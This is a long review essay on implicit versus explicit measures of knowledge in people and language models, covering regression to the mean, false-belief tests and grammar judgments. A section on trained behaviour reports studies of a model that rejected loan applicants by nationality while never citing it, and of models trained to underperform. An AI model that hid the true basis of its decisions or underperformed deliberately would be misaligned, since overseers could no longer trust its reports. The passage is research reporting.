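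Most of the people selected for low scores on the awareness test had, by chance, scored below their true level of awareness, and that chance error has no effect on how fast they search. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an extreme score on one measurement to score closer to the average on another.

Shanks checked this with data from 40 people in the experiment by Smyth and Shanks. Fourteen of them scored at or below chance in the first half of the awareness test, and they had been 116 milliseconds faster on repeated arrangements. If they had really been unaware, their scores should have stayed at chance in the second half, but they rose by eight percentage points. Practice doesn't explain the rise, because people picked for low scores in the second half had done better in the first. The one-variable model predicts that the "unaware" group should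 save less time than average, but they saved more, as the average for all 40 people was 81 milliseconds. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

The most heated dispute is over a 2012 experiment on unconscious arithmetic by Asael Sklar and colleagues. They showed sums such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" to one eye while flashing patterns at the other to keep the sum out of awareness. People then read a digit aloud slightly faster if it was the correct answer. But 34 of the 42 participants scored above chance on a test of whether they could see the sums. The researchers excluded 25 participants and found a 15-millisecond effect in the other 17. Shanks's one-variable model produced an 11-millisecond effect in its "unaware" group.

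Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, replied that Shanks had overestimated the problem and that his approach would lead researchers to reject real unconscious effects. They argued that regression matters little when an awareness test is reliable and its scores do not correlate with performance. Shanks and others answered in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* that the correlation is beside the point, because selection distorts the awareness score and leaves the performance score unbiased. What matters is the test's reliability, r, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people:

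true mean of selected people = group mean − r × (group mean − measured mean of selected people)

Suppose a group averages 60% on a two-choice awareness test and the people selected as unaware average 47%. If the test's reliability is 0.37, as Shanks found in the contextual cueing data, their true average is about 55%. If the reliability is 0.8, their true average is about 50%, which is chance, so the claim that they were unaware still holds. Sklar's awareness tests had reliabilities between 0.7 and 0.9, so the defenders are right that the bias was smaller there, but it was not zero. By the same formula, the true average of the 17 people Sklar kept would be about 53%, and that slight awareness might be enough to produce a 15-millisecond effect.

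### Kelley's paradox

Selecting items instead of people causes a similar problem. Many memory experiments compare brain activity for studied words that a person wrongly calls new with activity for new words that the person correctly calls new. *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* (Lee, Berry and Shanks, 2024) shows why a difference in brain activity doesn't establish unconscious memory, even though the person gave the same answer to both kinds of word.

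They imagine two groups of students whose true scores average 60 and 40, on an exam with a reliability of 0.5. Among students who scored about 50, those from the stronger group have a true average of about 55, because they were mostly unlucky, and those from the weaker group have a true average of about 45, because they were mostly lucky. This difference between students who seem equally good is Kelley's paradox, named after the statistician Truman Kelley. Studied words that a person calls new are like the unlucky students from the stronger group.

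The two sets of words would differ even without measurement error. If d′ is 1 and the response criterion is halfway between the averages for new and studied words, the new words below the criterion have an average strength of −0.51 and the studied ones −0.14, on a scale where the average new word is at zero. Many of the studied words fall just below the criterion. A brain signal that tracked ordinary conscious memory strength would therefore differ between the two sets, even without unconscious memory.

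### Remedies and remaining evidence

If researchers must select people by their awareness, Shanks recommends measuring it twice, for example by choosing the group with the odd-numbered questions and estimating its awareness with the even-numbered ones. It is better to avoid selection by shortening the training or weakening the stimulus until everyone is at chance on a long awareness test. Boris Sidis did something similar in the 1890s. He held cards so far away that people said they saw only a blur, yet they named the letter or digit more often than chance. Regression to the mean can't explain that result, although a strict criterion for reporting what they saw might. Malejka, Vadillo and colleagues suggest a Bayesian regression that estimates performance at zero awareness while allowing for error in both measures.

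Regression to the mean only partly explains some other evidence for implicit learning. Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a sound followed by a puff of air to the eye. People whom they classed as unaware of the link learned to blink at the sound if it overlapped with the puff, but not if there was a gap between the two. Shanks points out that awareness and learning were almost uncorrelated when the sound and puff overlapped and strongly correlated when there was a gap, so regression predicts this pattern of learning. But he concedes that it doesn't explain why the correlations differed.

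Another possible reply is that the awareness tests are impure, in Jacoby's sense. Someone who guesses where a missing T was may be drawing on the same unconscious learning that guides the search, so a score above chance need not show awareness. This is a reasonable defence against the meta-analysis, but it means that no result on these tests could count against unconscious learning. I think the evidence on contextual cueing supports the claim that people learn more than they can readily describe, but does not show that they are unaware of what they have learned.

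### Patterns that a model picks up from a prompt

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, gave similar tasks to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, the latter a reasoning model trained to work through a problem before it answers. In the first experiment, the models read short passages containing nine invented nouns. Some of the nouns formed their plural with "-ka", and each of the others had its own ending. The models then filled in plurals for six new nouns. The researchers did 15 runs in each of two conditions and compared the results with earlier results from people.

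| Use of "-ka" on new nouns | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

In the passages, "-ka" made up about 76% of the plurals in the first condition and 59% in the second, because the regular nouns were also the most frequent. Adults and o3-mini roughly matched these proportions. GPT-4o used the ending much less often, and hardly at all when most nouns were exceptions. When Ma and Xu asked the models afterwards what pattern they had noticed, o3-mini named "-ka" as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs in the first condition and 7 of 15 in the second. GPT-4o never named it, though in a few runs it said there was some regular pattern.

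So the model that generalised more like adults was also the one that could name the rule. In the second condition, the runs of o3-mini that named the rule also tended to use it more (r = 0.66). GPT-4o's 41.7% could come from learning without awareness or from sometimes copying a common ending. The explicit test also differs from the human one because the passages were still in the prompt when the question came, so a model could work out the rule then, whether or not it had used it before.

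A second experiment produced the opposite dissociation. The models read 24 sentences of an invented language and judged whether 96 more were correct. o3-mini rejected nearly all of them, including the correct ones, and in some runs wrote that a correct sentence had to match one of the examples. Yet when asked to repair faulty sentences, it referred back to the examples and succeeded almost every time. Its judgments were poor largely because its criterion for accepting a sentence was so strict. In a third experiment, with Alamia's two grammars and feedback after every answer, both models improved with practice and had less difficulty with the simpler grammar, as people had.

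### Behaviour that a model was trained into

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, is a harder test of self-description. It changes the model's weights, and the model can't reread the examples when asked about them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models could sometimes describe behaviour they had learned from fine-tuning, even though none of the examples described it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the case of a model trained on insecure code that can then state that its code is insecure.

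Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used three of Betley's settings and changed only a few weights in a single layer. The models described themselves accurately in 100% of answers after training on risky gambles and 85% after training on insecure code. In a game where the model had to get someone to say a secret word, the figures were 66% and 56% for two words. The researchers then added one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the original model's hidden activations and got about the same rates.

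This could be explained without assuming that the model knows anything about its own behaviour. In one test, the model had to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety. A vector that pushes every output towards risk would produce both risky gambles and the word "risk". The vectors for gambling and for code were also unrelated, which counts against the model having a general ability to inspect itself.

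*Do models say what they learn?* describes preliminary experiments that used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs, to train a small chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to approve loans for Canadians and reject Americans. The model had to write out its reasoning before each decision, but the content of that reasoning did not affect its reward. After training, 99.5% of its decisions on 2,000 new applications followed nationality, but it never gave nationality as a reason. When two applicants differed only in nationality and each spent $1,090 more than they earned, the model called the shortfall minor for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American.

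Nationality mostly affected the recommendation by slanting the written reasoning that led to it. When the researchers switched the nationality in the application but kept the original reasoning, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The model also seldom cited most of the other attributes that the researchers trained it to rely on. The main exception was whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses. The model may have avoided citing nationality because it had learned that this would be improper, but that reason applies less well to attributes such as occupation, which a lender might reasonably consider. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can't easily strengthen an explanation that the model never wrote.

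These findings are compatible with Betley's because Betley asked models directly about a general tendency, while the loan model had to explain one decision at a time. Newer work suggests that both kinds of self-report are weak without special training. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared a reasoning model with a standard one and found three biases in each that the model rarely mentioned. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would give in to pushback. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (r = 0.04). Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" with the same items gave 0.28. The models' answers therefore seem to reflect a general theory of how AI systems behave and little that is specific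 to the models themselves.

Special training can help models describe behaviour they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model to have known behaviours. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviour, and attached it to copies it had not been trained on. Models of three sizes described their behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time without the adapter. Adding it raised the rate to 37.7% for the smallest and 77.3% for the largest. The adapter also produces false alarms. In one test, two models trained to underperform reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers with the adapter, but models trained into other bad behaviour also reported it in 15.8% of theirs, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.56.

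The adapter's success, like a probe's, shows that a description of the trained behaviour can be decoded from the altered model, even when the model can't describe that behaviour unaided.

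## How toddlers and language models handle false beliefs

In the examples so far, the information has been a word, a flash or a pattern. People also keep track of what others believe, including beliefs they know to be wrong, and use this to predict what others will do. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states "theory of mind", and usually test it with a false-belief task.

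In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a version of the false-belief test about a boy called Maxi. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is at the playground, she moves it to a green one. Children were asked where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came home. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the older children, according to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026).

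Young children typically point to where the chocolate really is. One explanation is that they don't yet understand that a belief can misrepresent the world. According to Hannes Rakoczy, the standard picture from decades of explicit tests is that children track what others see and intend in their first two years, but come to understand beliefs only gradually, over the preschool years. The other explanation is that the task is too demanding, because a child has to follow the story, understand the question and hold back what she knows about the chocolate. If that is the problem, children should show the understanding earlier on a test without a question. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) make this case for tests in which infants only watch, which demands very little of them.

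### Infants who seemed to expect mistaken actions

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 15-month-olds by measuring how long they looked at events, since infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. In some versions the toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached for a box that didn't match her belief about where the toy was, even if the toy was in it.

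In *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds* (2007), Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra used an eye tracker to test whether 25-month-olds would anticipate a mistaken action. A woman sat behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. In two practice films, a puppet put a ball in a box, the windows lit up with a sound, and the woman reached through the window above the ball. In the test film, she turned away, and the puppet removed the ball from the scene. When she turned back and the windows lit up, the eye tracker recorded which window the infant looked at first.

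The test film had two versions. In one, the woman saw the ball go into the left box and then into the right one before she turned away, so she should have expected it on the right. In the other, she saw it go into the left box, and after she turned away the puppet moved it to the right box and then removed it. An infant who looked at the ball's last position would be correct in the first version but wrong in the second. Most of the 20 infants in the analysis looked at the correct window, and the study became one of the main pieces of evidence that infants understand false beliefs.

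### Failed replications

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original researchers, ran a much larger repeat of the study, reported in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. They showed the original films to 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest, and 90 remained after exclusions for inattention and other problems. In the second practice film, the infants needed only to expect the woman to reach for a ball she had just seen, but only 49 of the 90 (54%) looked at the correct window. Of those 49, 22 (45%) looked at the correct side in the test, which is no better than chance.

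The practice film was supposed to pick out infants who were predicting the woman's actions. In the original study, 20 of 31 infants passed it. If infants looked at random, a group of 31 would do at least that well about 7% of the time. Kampis and colleagues accept that the original infants may have passed the practice film by luck, and the test too. Selecting participants with a noisy measure causes the same problem in research on implicit learning.

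Other laboratories had already failed to find belief-based looking with versions of this method in toddlers, older children and even adults, who understand false beliefs. In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, Wang and Leslie (2016) found that both preschoolers and adults looked correctly when the object left the scene, but not when it moved to the other location. They argue that theory of mind includes a sensible default assumption that other people believe what we believe, and that gaze reveals this default. Kampis and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the adults predicted correctly but their eye movements didn't show it. On either account, a wrong look is poor evidence that someone can't work out what another person believes.

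### The 2025 multi-laboratory study

Researchers on both sides of the dispute, including Baillargeon, then collaborated on a test with new films. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, compared films in which a character knew where something was with films in which the character didn't. The 703 adults looked ahead differently in the two conditions. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where a character's goal would lead.

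This study didn't test false belief. Someone who notices only that Maxi doesn't know where the chocolate is has no reason to expect him to go to one cupboard rather than the other. To predict that he will go to the blue one, they must represent what he believes. Powell and colleagues point out that infants could pass some implicit false-belief tests by tracking only who knows and who doesn't. The adults' result is therefore compatible with this simpler tracking, and shows only that gaze can reveal it.

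The toddlers may have understood the difference between the characters without showing it in their gaze, a possibility Schuwerk and colleagues leave open, so the result doesn't show that they fail to understand false beliefs. But it does make anticipatory looking harder to rely on as evidence of early understanding. Kampis's infants hardly seemed to predict anything, whereas the pilot studies suggest that toddlers could predict actions with the new films. If toddlers' gaze doesn't reliably reflect the difference between knowledge and ignorance, there is little reason to trust it as a measure of whether they understand false beliefs, which are harder to track.

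In defense of early understanding, Baillargeon, David Buttelmann and Southgate argued in 2018 that some of the failed tests didn't get infants to predict actions at all, and so couldn't measure predictions based on belief. This is a fair criticism, but the same defect makes successes on those tests hard to interpret. Defenders can also point to other methods, such as the one Onishi and Baillargeon used, and to positive results with versions of the gaze test in apes and monkeys. However, researchers have also failed to replicate some of the infant results from other methods.

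A third reply draws on differences between children. Children whose parents often use words such as "think" and "understand" tend to do better later on the usual spoken tests. Roby (2018) found that this kind of talk also predicted how well two-and-a-half-year-olds did on an anticipatory-looking measure. If the toddlers' looks had been random, parents' talk would not have predicted them. But talkative parents may also have toddlers who follow stories better, which would help the children on both tests even if the tests don't measure the same understanding.

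Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) take an intermediate position. They propose that toddlers first understand beliefs in a practical way, when they respond directly to someone who is misinformed, and learn to make judgments about that person's view only at preschool age. If so, a toddler who passively watches a film may do worse than one who interacts with the mistaken person. Recent looking tests still produce null results. For example, Grazzani and Conte (2026) found no sign of implicit false-belief understanding in toddlers who watched an object with two identities. The evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs is considerably weaker than it seemed in 2007, though no one has shown that they lack this understanding.

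### Moldy crisps and a gap in the other direction

Language models can be right about what a character knows and then fail to use it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote a test around this gap. In one of its stories, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and a supermarket shopper called Mary takes it to the checkout. The model then answers three separate questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (No, because she can't see into the can.)
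2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (She will pay.)
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes, given what she knew.)

The first question is an explicit test of what the model represents about Mary. The second and third require the same information but don't ask for it. Gu and colleagues avoided words such as "sees" and "thinks" in the stories because they could hint to a model that someone's knowledge matters. They used language models to write 3,600 stories in ten kinds of setting, such as shops and hospitals, and kept the 1,147 that three human judges all accepted. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

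| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The last three, which are reasoning models, did better on judgments than the other three, but still much worse than on the first question. Scores of 10% or 15% are too low to come from guessing. The models with those scores usually labeled Mary's purchase unreasonable, as it would be for someone who knew about the mold. They resemble the three-year-olds who predict that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, except that the models can identify what the character doesn't know.

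Gu and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding the first question and the model's own answer to the prompt for the other two. This reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 96.9% on actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgments. GPT-4o rose to 82.8% on actions but only 42.2% on judgments, and Llama-3.1-405B still scored 25.8% on judgments. The reminder added no new facts about the story, so the models' low scores on actions came largely from failing to use an answer they could already give. But it also indicated that the character's knowledge was relevant.

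Telling the models to think step by step helped less. GPT-4o improved to 62.8% on actions, Llama-3.1-405B didn't improve at all, and all three stayed below 40% on judgments. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o wrote that the neighbor, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning ran to several sentences but didn't address whether the neighbor could know about the snake.

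The high scores on the first question may overstate what some models understand. The character is unaware of the problem in all 1,147 stories, so the correct answer is always no. As in the older studies of inattentional blindness, the test gives a hit rate but no false alarm rate. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 91.8% on this question, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. A habit of answering no would produce that odd result. The correct judgment is also always that the action was reasonable, so a model that tends to disapprove of any story with a hazard in it will do badly whatever it represents about Mary. Stories in which the character knows about the problem would separate these habits from sensitivity to what the character knows.

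### Newer results

Most of the models that Gu and colleagues tested are now old, and even GPT-5 dates from August 2025. The most recent rerun, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026), used only small models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on actions and 26.2% on judgments. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for a model of the same name, so the size of the gap depends partly on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers.

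A reminder raised this model's score on actions to 63.2%. Showing it an already answered question about the same story raised the action score to 66.0% but lowered its score on judgments to 14.0%. In other tests the gap was small, and in one, Qwen-2.5-7B was better at applying mental states than at identifying them. Saxena and colleagues conclude that some failures are recoverable, but say the gap in frontier models remains an open question.

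In an experiment more like the Maxi story, published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models assigned probabilities to the containers where a character might look for a moved object. GPT-5 was nearly perfect, and information about where the object had gone didn't affect its answers, while GPT-4o was erratic. But in *CogBattery* (2026), which compares language models with people on psychological tasks, models averaged 77% on false-belief stories, compared with 98% for people.

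GPT-5's score of 64.4% on the actions in *SimpleToM* therefore probably doesn't reflect a general inability to predict mistaken actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may apply what they know about beliefs only when a text looks like a theory-of-mind problem. A story about moldy crisps looks like a problem about food safety, so models may not apply that knowledge to it.

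### Do a model's predictions and inferences agree?

A person who understands how beliefs cause actions can predict a likely action from a belief and infer a belief from an action. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's predictions and inferences agreed with each other. In their first setting, a character such as Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Some prompts state his tastes and what he believes is inside, and the model predicts which container he will open. Other prompts state what he did, and the model infers his beliefs, his tastes or both.

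Bayes' rule connects the two tasks:

P(belief | action, tastes) ∝ P(action | belief, tastes) × P(belief | tastes)

Suppose Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges. A model gives a 0.9 probability that he will walk to the basket if he thinks the box holds only oranges, and 0.1 if he thinks it holds apples. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand and he walks to the basket, the model should infer with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9 that he thinks the box holds only oranges. If it gives 0.5, its inference doesn't come from the same understanding as its prediction.

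GPT-4o's inferences did not agree closely with its predictions. It also fell short on an easier check, in which the researchers fed a belief or taste it had inferred back into the prediction task to see whether it would predict the action it had been asked to explain. They then moved the same logical problem to a film festival, replacing the nearby box with a film starting in 5 minutes and the distant basket with one starting in 90 minutes. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated only moderately (r = 0.48). Its inferences about beliefs correlated more strongly across the settings (r = 0.78) than its inferences about tastes (r = 0.18).

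Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no theory of mind in the sense of one consistent model of how minds produce behavior. Their results are evidence against a single, general model of this kind, but they compared the scores with perfect consistency, which people might not reach either. They also tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, and newer language models have since overtaken it.

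### "Thinks" and "goes to get"

The gap between belief and action also appears in base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to answer questions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 open models, some of them base models, stories in which one character puts an object away and another moves it. The first character either sees the move (a true belief) or doesn't (a false belief). The researchers then compared the probabilities that the models gave the two locations as the next word after either a statement of belief ("Ed thinks the keys are in the") or an action based on that belief ("Ed goes to get the keys from the").

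OLMo 2 7B, a base model with seven billion weights, assigned a higher probability to the correct location than to the incorrect one in 56% of false-belief stories after "thinks" and in 4% after "goes to get". Larger versions did better, but the true-belief stories show that "thinks" had another effect.

| Correct location more probable | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" |
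|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

After "thinks", both models favored the object's original location even when Ed had watched it move, which is a shift in response criterion. If we count the original location as a yes and a false belief as the signal, the 32B model's sensitivity to what Ed saw (d′) is almost the same with both wordings, at about 1.7 after "thinks" and 1.6 after "goes to get". The 13B model scores much higher on false beliefs after "thinks", but its d′ is lower, at about 0.7 compared with 1.4.

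Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to treat "thinks" as a hint that a belief is wrong, because people seldom say "Ed thinks the keys are in the hall" when they know the keys are there. To test this, they took the average difference in hidden activations between the two wordings and added it to an instruction-tuned version of the 7B model. After "goes to get", this made the model better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, as the word "thinks" had done.

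van Duijn and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, cite it when they argue that a base model may show an understanding in its probabilities that it can't express in the format a test requires. That may well be true, but the experiment scored only probabilities. It didn't compare them with answers that the models wrote.

Internal measurements show that models can keep a character's belief separate from the facts. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Zhu and others (2024) trained probes on two models with about seven billion weights each. The probes could decode both what the character believed and what was true. Changing the activations along the directions the probes had found changed the models' answers, so the models used this information to answer questions about beliefs. The mechanism may not be specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve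 a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, traced the answers of Qwen2.5-14B to components that detect when any representation, such as an outdated photograph, differs from the current facts.

No one seems to have tried such an intervention while a model chose its own actions in a game that depends on what other players believe. That would show whether the representation guides behavior when nobody asks about beliefs. The reminders in *SimpleToM* suggest it often doesn't, since models improved when they saw an answer they had already given. A model's correct statement about what someone believes is therefore weak evidence that it will predict that person's behavior correctly. In the research on toddlers, the implicit test provided the weak evidence, because where toddlers looked often didn't reflect a prediction.

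## Grammar measured by sentence probability and by asking

People can reject "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" immediately, even if they can't state the rule it breaks. Linguists have long used such judgments as evidence of the grammar that speakers know. Researchers can ask a language model which of two sentences is grammatical, or they can compare the probabilities it gives them, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did with the places where Ed might look for his keys. Comparing probabilities is an implicit test, because nobody asks the model about grammar. The two tests often disagree, and linguists dispute which one shows a model's knowledge of grammar.

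### Comparing two sentences

A minimal pair consists of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ as little as possible. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each word after the words before it. This number is tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

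*minicons* (Misra, 2022) presents a free program that adds up the natural log probabilities of a sentence's tokens. In an example on the program's PyPI page, a small model, DistilGPT2, gives a total of −39.88 for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and −42.76 for the same sentence with "is" in place of "are". The difference is 2.88, so the model assigns the grammatical sentence about 18 times the probability of the ungrammatical one (e^2.88 ≈ 18).

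The first five words are the same in both sentences, so their log probabilities cancel. The difference comes from the verb and from how well "on the table" follows it. The noun next to the verb, "cabinet", would take "is" on its own, so a model that matched verbs to the nearest noun would probably get this pair wrong.

A model's accuracy is the share of sentence pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each testing one kind of contrast. People's combined judgments agreed with 96.4% of the labels. The best models of the time were reliable on agreement between words but struggled with subtler rules, such as those for where "ever" can appear.

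Sentence probability, like the answer margin, is computed from a model's outputs, although researchers sometimes describe it as a view of the model's internal knowledge.

### Asking about the same sentences

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares measuring a model's probabilities directly with metalinguistic prompting, which means asking the model about language. The direct method reads the probabilities the model assigns to "is" and "are" straight after "The keys to the cabinet". A metalinguistic prompt puts that phrase inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. If the model answered perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities, but it may not.

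The study tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion weights, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The models did four tasks. They predicted the last word of a sentence, chose between two possible last words (such as whether an archer released an arrow or an interview), judged whether a single sentence was good English, and picked the better of two sentences. The last two tasks, which tested grammar, used 735 minimal pairs. Each task had three prompts, and the least direct one put the most text between the sentence and the model's answer.

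Measuring probability directly nearly always gave the best results. Exceptions included a small test in Chinese, where GPT-3.5 preferred the grammatical sentence about 60% of the time by probability and 80% when asked. Hu and Levy also found that the strength of the models' preferences under the two methods was highly correlated for some combinations of task and prompt, but the correlation weakened as the task moved away from predicting a word and as the prompt became less direct.

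Some of the direct method's advantage over prompts about single sentences probably comes from the format. The direct method compares two probabilities, so it forces a choice and doesn't depend on a well-placed threshold. As expected, models that could do the task at all improved when the prompt showed them both sentences. But the direct method usually still did better, so the threshold isn't the whole explanation.

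Hu and Levy suggest that a model's sentence probabilities correspond to Chomsky's competence, and that its answers when asked correspond to performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected this distinction for language models. He argued that a person can correct a grammatical slip with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities however long it has, so its failures are failures of competence. That argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since extra time can change their answers.

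### Why questions are harder for small models

Asking a system about grammar adds task demands, such as understanding the question and replying in the required format. Task demands are distinct from difficulty. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds the demand of reading, whereas using larger numbers makes the test harder without adding task demands.

Some psychologists think that the demands of a task can hide toddlers' abilities. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) reasoned that if the same is true of language models, the gap between accuracy measured by probability and accuracy measured by asking should be widest in the least capable models. They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. To compare gaps fairly at different levels of accuracy, they used log odds, the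 logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that scores 90% by probability and 60% when asked has a gap of log 9 − log 1.5, or about 1.8.

The gap shrank as models grew, but for grammar the trend was only just significant (p = 0.046). Two families, Pythia and OLMo, showed almost no change because they hardly beat guessing on the questions at any size tested. The trend was clearer for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005). When Hu and Frank compared choosing an answer with writing one, the gap shrank with model size on number puzzles but not significantly on trick questions. They also followed one OLMo model through its training. Its word predictions levelled off early by the direct method but kept improving when the researchers asked for them.

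A small model's wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the rule. Likewise, when an ability seems to appear only in large models, smaller models may already have the underlying knowledge but be unable to handle the question.

### Whether a model's answers draw on its own probabilities

If large models can cope with the question, they might answer it by consulting their own probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this in 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts. For each pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, they computed two numbers:

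direct margin = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

answer margin = log P("1") − log P("2")

The answer margin comes from prompting the model to reply "1" or "2". When a prompt showed both sentences, the margin was averaged over the two orders to cancel out any habit of choosing the first option.

All the models beat chance by both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion weights were more accurate when measured by sentence probability, and the larger ones were more accurate when asked. But the two methods agreed only weakly. Song and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They used kappa because two methods that are each right on 90% of pairs will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are unrelated.

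A correlation between a model's two margins wouldn't by itself show introspection, because similar models make similar judgments. Suppose model A's answers correlate at 0.20 with its own probabilities, at 0.10 with those of an unrelated model, and at 0.20 with those of a nearly identical model. Then A's answers contain nothing specific to A. Song and colleagues therefore counted a model as introspecting only if its answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. The most similar models they compared were OLMo models that differed only in their random initial weights.

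They ran this comparison on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed most. More similar models predicted each other better, so the answers contained information about grammar. But a model's answers did not correlate especially well with its own probabilities, and the correlation within a single model never exceeded 0.25. The same was true when they analysed only the largest models.

One objection is that the prompts asked about grammar, and a model could judge grammar well without reporting how probable it finds a sentence. A second experiment largely meets this objection. In it, the models chose the better next word for passages from Wikipedia and the news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. This task is much closer to what the probabilities measure, and a model's own probabilities still had no advantage.

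This is a null result, and Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might behave differently. It also concerns only one kind of introspection. Other experimenters test another kind by altering a model's activations and asking whether it detects the change. But the result weakens earlier evidence from Felix Binder and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Their study did not compare nearly identical models, so the advantage could reflect ordinary differences between the models.

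### The case for asking

In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models tended to answer yes and often failed to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researchers regard this as the fair test because people take it too. They argued in 2024 that a model that needs a matched pair to recognise an ungrammatical sentence differs from people, who can judge a sentence on its own. They also argued that if probability reflected grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

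Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, paired each of the 80 sentences with a matching one and compared the probabilities the models gave the two. The models scored at or near ceiling on every construction except centre embedding, which places one clause inside another, as in "The rat the cat chased escaped". People scored only 47.1% on those sentences. The less probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer people accepted it (r = −0.74 and −0.67 for two models).

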